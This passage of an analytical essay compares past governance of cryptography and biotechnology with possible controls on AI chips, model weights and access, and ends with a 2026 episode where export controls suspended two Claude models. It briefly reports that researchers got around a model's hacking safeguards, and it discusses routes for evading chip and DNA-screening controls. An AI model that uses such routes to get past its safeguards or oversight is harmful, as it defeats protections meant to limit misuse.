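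The NSA's files from the 1990s could settle how much the export controls achieved. They should record how often analysts read messages protected by 40-bit keys, and how often their targets switched to PGP or a foreign product. If most important targets switched early, the controls mainly weakened the security of innocent people, but if many never switched, weak defaults were a more powerful tool than cryptographers tend to admit.

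American law on AI would become clearer if the government banned a company from publishing a model's weights and an appeals court ruled on the ban. The court would have to decide whether weights are speech, and whether the government can stop publication because of a danger that officials predict but cannot yet demonstrate.

Enforcement depends on whether training stays concentrated. Volunteers have already trained modest language models on computers in different places connected over the internet. If a group using only home computers matched a recent frontier model, training would be much more like encryption, and Horowitz's slogan would be a good guide to what governments can enforce. As long as such groups remain far behind, the slogan applies better to copying AI models than to training them.

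## Biotechnology: pauses, bans and a treaty without inspections

Dangerous biological work takes less equipment than enriching uranium and more skill than running an encryption program. The organisms reproduce, researchers publish most of their methods, and a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Some controls on biology have failed, but biologists have also held back from several kinds of work they knew how to do, which suggests that controls can work even without a scarce material to count.

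### A phone call and a letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the virus's DNA would multiply inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She told Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, about the plan, and he telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991). Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and decided not to go ahead.

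Two years later Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms into what is called recombinant DNA. Scientists who heard his talk asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that might spread genes from animal viruses through bacteria. The committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

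Berg's committee had no power to enforce its request for a pause, but everyone complied. Time's *Doomsday* compared the pause to Szilard's campaign of 1939, but Berg asked for much less. Biologists could still publish freely and continue most of their work, and the pause lasted only seven months.

### Matching the precautions to the risk

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the paused research. Sixteen of them were journalists, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025).

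The scientists at Asilomar agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precaution. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that were meant to die outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to put off a few experiments that seemed too risky for any existing laboratory, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs.

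The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three degrees of weakening for the organisms used, and specified which combination each type of experiment required. Anyone who wanted NIH money had to follow them.

The organisers had expected to relax the precautions as they learned more. In 1977 infectious disease specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears by exposing mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH loosened the guidelines substantially from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. The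 weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers thought, but by then this made little difference.

Since the danger proved to be close to nil, the episode cannot show how well the precautions would have worked against a real one. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, explains why they might not have been enough. The average wait before an organism escapes is

average wait = 1 ÷ (escapes per month)

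If organisms escape once a month and better procedures halve that rate, the average wait for an escape grows from one month to two. This is a great improvement if the organism causes stomach aches, because there will be half as many outbreaks, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it delays the destruction by only a month on average.

### Why the pause held

The usual explanation is that the field was small and had one main source of money. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH a few months after the meeting, writes that basic biology depended on public funds. NIH grants also supported laboratories in Europe, which gave American officials some influence there.

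Funding explains compliance with the guidelines better than compliance with the pause, which the NIH did not enforce. Grace attributes compliance with the pause mainly to informal pressure among people who knew one another. The signatories of the 1974 letter included many of the field's leading figures, so a young biologist who ignored it would have offended the people who reviewed papers and grant applications.

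Fear of legal consequences and political control also helped. On the last night at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and universities if their experiments hurt anyone. His talk frightened the audience, which approved the recommendations by a large majority the next day. Many participants also hoped to keep politicians from writing the rules. They succeeded at the national level, although Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

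Surprisingly, Grace found that companies followed the NIH guidelines more strictly than most universities did, even though nobody required companies to follow them. Companies could afford good facilities, had more to lose from a lawsuit, and gave up very little by taking precautions. A rule that delayed a valuable product for years would have been a much harder test of their voluntary compliance.

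### What the organisers left out

Critics object that the scientists at Asilomar chose which questions to discuss. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. The historian Susan Wright argues in Biosafety Now's *spineless again* that they had to exclude these topics, because the meeting's purpose was to support a decision to let the NIH develop voluntary safety controls.

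Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, reply that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They may be right, since 150 biologists were unlikely to settle the ethics of altering human embryos in four days. But the organisers did not return to the larger questions afterwards, and the people who judged the risks of the experiments also wanted to do them. Pollack thought he would probably have explained away his worries if they had concerned his own work.

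Some scientists also stood to make money. In 1974 Boyer and Stanley Cohen, both signatories of Berg's letter, applied for a patent on their method. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), Berg learned of the application before Asilomar but kept quiet because it could have made the meeting look like a way to restart profitable research. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut argues that this style of self-regulation protects scientists' independence for a while but ultimately leads to distrust.

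### A treaty that nobody inspects

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which covers the weapons that the organisers left out, came into force a month after the meeting. Its members promise never to develop, make or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Nearly every country has joined, but the convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can only consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

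The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, began expanding its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed. It hid the work behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and used the new genetic methods. Ken Alibek, a senior official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but without inspections the Soviet scientists had no good way to check.

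In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of more than a million people, and killed at least 66 of them. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, but several Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 Meselson was allowed to investigate in the city. His team mapped where the victims had been on one day that April and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. It had taken 13 years and a change of regime for outsiders to establish what happened.

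Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the treaty. In July 2001 the United States rejected it and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat but might expose secrets from drug companies and biodefence research. Supporters answered that visits did not have to catch every cheat as long as they made cheating riskier. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already visited commercial factories, so the worry about trade secrets was not a decisive objection.

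The worry about detection is better founded. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a weapons maker can destroy a stock of bacteria and regrow it from a trace, so measuring stocks would show very little. Inspectors would instead have to judge whether a factory's equipment, staff and records fitted its stated purpose. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work.

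Most governments probably comply with the convention, because germs are unreliable weapons that can infect the attacker's own troops, and nearly everyone finds them repellent. But the convention has no inspections, so nobody can say how many governments have cheated.

### Edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, which found relevant policies in 96 of 106 countries. Seventy-five of those countries prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. That is impressive agreement about a technology less than ten years old, but 31 of the 106 countries had no clear ban. The survey also counted guidelines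 that carry no legal penalty.

China had such guidelines in November 2018, when the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had changed a gene called CCR5 to protect them from HIV, which their father carried, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none raised a public alarm. He Jiankui expected to become famous and went ahead despite their advice. Berg, who cared what his colleagues thought, had stopped after a single phone call in 1971.

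In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. By then a third gene-edited child had been born. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime in its own right, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

Scientists disagreed about what should follow. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that the organisers of a summit in Hong Kong, where He Jiankui defended his work, called clinical trials too risky but thought it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards them. A group that included Emmanuelle Charpentier, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the editing method, called for a moratorium. The World Health Organization published a framework in 2021 and recommended a review after three years. *Navigating the human gene editing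 scene and proposing a new governance framework* (2026) found no such review by the end of 2025 and described rules worldwide as fragmented and largely voluntary.

Private investors are now funding research on embryo editing. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company whose backers include Sam Altman, raised about $30 million for this work. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Another start-up launched that year under the name Manhattan Project and later renamed itself Manhattan Genomics. Both companies say they will establish whether editing is safe before anyone tries to have a child from an edited embryo. In May 2025, three medical and industry groups had called for a ten-year international moratorium.

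These companies do not need public grants, and their customers can travel. Three-person IVF, which combines DNA from two women and a man, shows where this could lead. American regulators cannot approve it, but a STAT investigation in 2026 found clinics in countries without rules routinely selling it to foreigners. Scholars and officials in South Africa were publicly debating in 2026 whether to allow heritable editing.

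### Pathogens and public money

The United States has controlled risky work on pathogens mainly by deciding which research to fund. After two teams altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread between ferrets, influenza researchers agreed to a pause that lasted most of 2012. In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals, though only a handful of projects went through it.

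In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a pathogen new abilities that could cause serious harm. He also gave officials 120 days to replace the existing rules, but they took more than 14 months. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the new policy the first explicit prohibition on such work.

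Under the new rules, dated 20 July (United States Government, 2026), scientists must state in writing whether a proposed project falls within the definition, and their institution must certify the answer. An independent board reviews borderline proposals, normally within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists said the rules did not apply. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies were due to put the policy into effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

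Earlier American rules relied on lists of particular pathogens, while the new ones rely on a judgement about what an experiment might produce. This covers organisms that nobody thought to list but leaves scientists less sure of what is allowed. The American Society for Microbiology objects that such broad categories will hamper the response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of gain-of-function work, welcomes case-by-case review because no list could cover everything (Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). The disagreement may partly depend on how often the board approves experiments, which nobody yet knows.

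The policy's largest gap is private research. Institutions that receive federal money must report risky work funded by other sources, but the government acknowledges that stopping such work would require action by Congress. The policy also bars funding for research in "countries of concern". This may keep American money out of dangerous projects, but it also means officials can no longer set safety conditions through grants in those countries.

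Designing an organism on a computer remains eligible for funding, unless a foreign person or institution of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology. A ban would have had a drawback, because AI-designed viruses can be useful. In October 2026, researchers announced that they had treated a patient with AI-designed viruses that attack bacteria.

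### Checking orders for DNA

Screening DNA orders is the closest thing biology has to a control on fissile material. A genetic design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, and most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies check the customer's identity and compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. A group of firms that says it represents about 80 per cent of the market has done so voluntarily since 2009.

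Buyers can evade the screening of synthetic DNA orders by going to the least careful seller. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen their orders. Trump's order of May 2025 called for a stronger version of this rule within 90 days, but officials missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025.

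Better technology can weaken the control in two ways. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench could let customers avoid the companies' checks, unless the manufacturers build the same checks into the machines. AI can also design proteins that work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that commercial screening software had missed many such designs. They had warned the software's makers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. That is a good result, but the makers will have to keep updating the software.

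### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins are made from left-handed building blocks and DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror-image bacterium, with every handed molecule reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. They argued that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which work by recognising molecular shapes. They thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away. Some of them had been working towards creating one and gave up that goal.

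Institutions responded quickly to mirror organisms, even though the danger is distant. Scientists discussed it at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, though it mentions them only in a footnote. Imperiale and Casadevall, two microbiologists who have defended some gain-of-function research, concluded in June 2026 that the risks of mirror organisms "far outweigh any benefits". In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson replies that their own test, applied consistently, would also rule out dangerous gain-of-function work.

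Grace's arithmetic helps to explain why nobody proposes making mirror bacteria in high-containment labs. Better containment would only delay an escape that could be irreversible. Researchers have also given up very little under the agreement so far, because chemists may still make the mirror-image molecules that drug companies want.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who could do it | Dependence on public money | Commercial gain | Moral agreement | Result |
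|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small field | High | Large, but years away | Broad support for caution | Pause held for seven months |
| Biological weapons | Many governments | Total | None | Very strong | Most states seem to comply, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Heritable editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Low | Possibly large | Strong, with growing dissent | Three children known to have been born |
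| Risky pathogen research | Specialist laboratories | High | Small | Scientists divided | Repeated pauses, then a US funding ban |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | High | Small | Nearly unanimous among those who have spoken | No known attempt to finish one |

Moral agreement did not stop the Soviet Union or He Jiankui, who both worked in secret. It seems to work best on people who need their peers' approval. Governments can withhold public money, but this only influences people who want it. Restraint has been easiest where the forbidden work offered little profit and scientists could get most of what they wanted by other means.

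AI shares one of the conditions that helped in 1974, since only a few companies can train frontier models, and their leaders know one another and could all be reached in an afternoon. The other conditions are mostly missing. Private investors pay for the work, so no body like the NIH can make safety a condition of nearly everyone's funding. The commercial gain is also immediate. Berg came to believe that the prospect of commercial products ended interest in banning recombinant DNA research, and he advised scientists to ally with the public before companies become involved. In AI, companies are already involved. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace also cites, suspected that even biologists could not repeat Asilomar today, because there are more of them and they compete harder.

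Moral agreement about AI is weaker as well. Almost nobody defends anthrax bombs, but hundreds of millions of people use AI models and many like the results. A ban limited to superintelligence, such as Miotti's, would resemble the campaign against mirror life, because it would forbid something that does not yet exist and leave useful products alone. But chemists can tell a mirror molecule from a mirror organism, while AI developers have no equally clear place to stop. Each step towards the forbidden system is also likely to be more profitable than the one before.

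Companies' behaviour under the NIH guidelines is the best evidence from biotechnology on the other side. It suggests that private developers may accept safety rules that cost little compared with the product, especially if they fear being sued. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would give up the product, and the temporary pauses that some AI companies announced in 2026 do not settle that either.

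### Tests now under way

Researchers could use the American funding ban to test how much biologists' restraint depends on money. They could count the published experiments that meet the new definition in the five years before and after the policy, separating federally funded work from work with private or foreign funding. If the work moved to other funders, money was the main restraint. If it declined everywhere, professional opinion probably mattered more. The count would miss secret work, so a decline would be weaker evidence than a move to other funders.

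Embryo editing will test whether moral agreement can hold once companies can profit from breaking it. Suppose a well-funded company could start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in a country that had no ban, and its scientists considered the method reasonably safe. If it still held back for ten years because investors, doctors and customers wanted nothing to do with it, that would be a much better precedent for voluntary restraint in AI than Asilomar. If clinics began advertising edited babies within a year or two, the better lesson for AI would be to pass binding laws before the product is ready to sell.

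## Chips, model weights and access: what can be controlled in AI

Belfield and O'Keefe propose that governments control AI by controlling chips. This may be possible because chips, unlike germs, do not multiply. Inspectors cannot control germs by counting them, since a trace too small to see can grow to refill a tank. The amount of control governments would gain depends on how many chips a frontier model requires, how fast that number falls, and how easily people can get a finished model without training one.

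### Few suppliers

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in detail that chips are the input to AI that governments can count. Governments can also look up a chip's speed, and whoever has the chips can keep others from using them. Data and methods, by contrast, are easy to copy, and researchers' skill is hard to measure.

Nvidia designs most AI chips and had more than 90 per cent of the data-centre market when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC usually manufactures the chips, printing the circuits onto silicon with ASML machines that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Most finished chips go to data centres, many of which belong to a few cloud companies that rent out computing power. The United States can restrict chips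 that never enter the country because it claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology.

New suppliers could weaken this control, but they need time. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made fairly advanced chips for Huawei with older machines, at a higher cost and with more defects. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

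### The size of a training run

Belfield would have companies notify their government before a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip can in theory do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a more realistic figure. If the developer wants to finish in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, it needs

chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

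A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues, so the 29,000 chips would draw about 37 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. That excludes cooling and the equipment that connects the servers. At roughly $30,000 per H100, the chips would cost almost $900 million.

A company could hardly buy and power all this without its suppliers noticing. But Sastry and colleagues caution that a government could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial building. Inspectors who found the building still would not know what its computers were doing, since most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. They could count the chips to work out the most AI training the owner could have done, but the count would not show what the owner had actually trained.

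A secret project could also use fewer chips for longer. With 2,900 chips, the same run would take 1,000 days. By then other developers would probably have better models, so the slower run makes sense only for someone who wants a particular dangerous ability and does not mind being behind.

### Better methods

Nuclear inspectors can assume a fixed amount of plutonium per bomb, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, compared more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the rate had reached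 about four-fold a year.

These rates have very different consequences for the 100-day training run. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the number of chips needed after *t* years is

29,000 ÷ gᵗ

| Yearly improvement | Chips after one year | Chips after three years | Power after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 16,000 | 4,900 | 6 megawatts |
| 3-fold | 9,600 | 1,100 | 1.4 megawatts |
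| 4-fold | 7,200 | 450 | 0.6 megawatts |
| 6-fold | 4,800 | 135 | 0.2 megawatts |

The six-fold rate is slightly above the range that Ho and colleagues found, but nobody can rule it out. At that rate, 17 servers would be enough after three years, and they would fit in an ordinary office building. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

Developers with few chips may gain less from better methods than these averages suggest. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements on small models and surveyed other research to find out where the gains had come from. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues implied about 22,000-fold. Much of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute. If future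 improvements also work best at large scale, the number of chips needed will fall more slowly for a small group than for a large company.

Chip controls can also aim at the frontier as it moves, since companies with many chips can use the better methods too. If a leader and a rival know the same methods, the rival's lag in years is

lag = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

where *R* is how many times more compute the leader has. A rival with a tenth as much compute is about two years behind if efficiency improves three-fold a year, and about 15 months behind if it improves six-fold.

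Such a lag is useful against a rival government but much less so against terrorists, who need only a model good enough for their purpose. Sastry and colleagues accept that chip controls would mostly affect *when* people get dangerous abilities. They want governments and companies to use the time to build defences, helped by the larger models that no one else can train.

### Where the uranium comparison fails

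Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, but they say the analogy is inexact. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. Data are the raw material, and the trained model is the product. Bomb-makers need the enriched uranium itself, so nuclear inspectors can track the centrifuges and also measure the uranium. AI inspectors could track the chips, but a model is a file, so they could not weigh it or trace it with a radiation detector.

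Chips are also harder to find than uranium. Customs officers can detect some nuclear material by its radiation, and inspectors can measure the radiation from a sample to check an operator's account of it. A crate of AI chips looks much like a crate of other electronics. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving every chip a tamper-resistant identity and recording each sale in an international registry, but the registry would show that a chip was missing only if someone checked that it was where its owner claimed.

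The more serious difference is that people can publish or steal weights, which lets others skip the most expensive part of the work. The 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example would fill about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A thief could send that over a one-gigabit internet connection in under half an hour. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, which is more than enough to run the model.

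### Getting a model without the chips

How much this weakens chip controls depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about a year in November 2024 and about three months on average in October 2025. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may not have narrowed that much. The gap can also be larger than benchmark scores suggest, because developers may tune their models to well-known tests and companies sometimes wait months to release their best models.

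A developer can also imitate a strong model without seeing its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. In 2025, a Stanford-led team collected 1,000 questions with worked answers from one of Google's models and used them to train an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model, s1, did much better than the original on competition mathematics. But Alibaba had already spent far more compute on the original model, so s1 is not evidence that anyone can build a strong model from scratch with so little compute.

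Companies try to stop rivals from doing this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a busy programmer. The figures are Anthropic's own and do not measure how much the rivals' models improved as a result.

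Developers could also spread training over many sites to avoid building one large, visible data centre. But the chips have to keep exchanging their corrections to the weights, and the internet is much slower than the cables inside a data centre. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect reduced this traffic about 400-fold and trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion word fragments, using up to 112 chips on three continents. By the earlier rule of thumb, this took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. Google has trained frontier models across several of its own data centres, but those were large sites with fast private links. Splitting a run between a few large sites does little to hide it, and nobody has publicly trained a frontier model across thousands of small ones.

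### Chip exports since 2022

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 7 October 2022. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes the first rules, which also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The limits applied to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which calculates about as fast as an H100 for AI work but exchanges data more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

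DeepSeek had H800s by then. It used 2,048 of them for about two months to train DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024 and matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, roughly, on many tests. Based on the published size of the model and its data, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixth of the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4. The result is good evidence of how much improved methods can achieve. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China when it made them, so the result is poor evidence about a strict control, though many people took it as proof that chip controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

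Smugglers supplied others. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If one buyer got them all, 140,000 chips would be enough for almost five of the 29,000-chip training runs at once. The range is wide because nobody tracks most chips after the first sale. BIS has had limited means to enforce its rules. In July 2026 it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. It had not added anyone to its export blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global (2026).

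The US government has also repeatedly changed its rules on which chips companies can sell to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to comply with earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licences for certain more powerful chips. It limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to American customers. Buyers must also screen their own customers so that banned organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

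The cap of half the American volume is not very tight. If American customers bought 58,000 units of an eligible chip that matched the H100's speed, Chinese customers could buy 29,000, enough for the example run. But a licence does not guarantee a sale. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that officials had approved small amounts of its H200 chip for Chinese customers, that it had earned nothing from them yet, and that it did not know whether China would allow the imports.

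Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this in November 2026 with a rule meant to stop companies from getting round the export controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries.

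The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for a chip is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. With 750 chips, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take

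10²⁶ ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds

or more than ten years. The limit looks strict today, but if methods improve three-fold a year, the same 750 chips could match that run in about 143 days after three years. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent this. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year.

BIS also anticipated that data centres might divide the work to stay under the limit. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sites that share computing resources or workloads are counted together, and chips already in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if their use changes. Sellers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that suppliers now need licences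 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips will end up elsewhere, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The administration made it harder for Chinese companies to rent powerful chips in November, after making it easier for them to buy some of these chips in January.

### A rule for closed weights

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control model weights directly. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced worldwide controls on chips and on "certain closed artificial intelligence (AI) model weights". Companies would have needed a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would normally have refused to grant one, according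 to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule also covered certain closed models that foreign developers trained on chips made with American technology.

BIS did not control published weights. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, so the control would have narrowed as open models improved. The exemption was sensible, because requiring a licence to export a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. But it also meant that open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, would have helped to determine the scope of the American rule.

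Nobody found out how well the weights control worked, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the control remained in the regulations until BIS removed it in the November 2026 rule. When the government first restricted access to a particular frontier model, in June 2026, it therefore still had a written control on weights that it had said it would not enforce.

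### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners who would use it to defend computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), ordered the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*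 (2026), Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the export controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the government's action the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

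Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's later tests, in which several models it considered less capable, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not take these particular abilities away from anyone. But Anthropic had a stake in the result, because the claim it was testing had led to the withdrawal of its product. The government may also have worried more about what someone might extract next than about what the researchers had already extracted, since the underlying model was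 far better at hacking.

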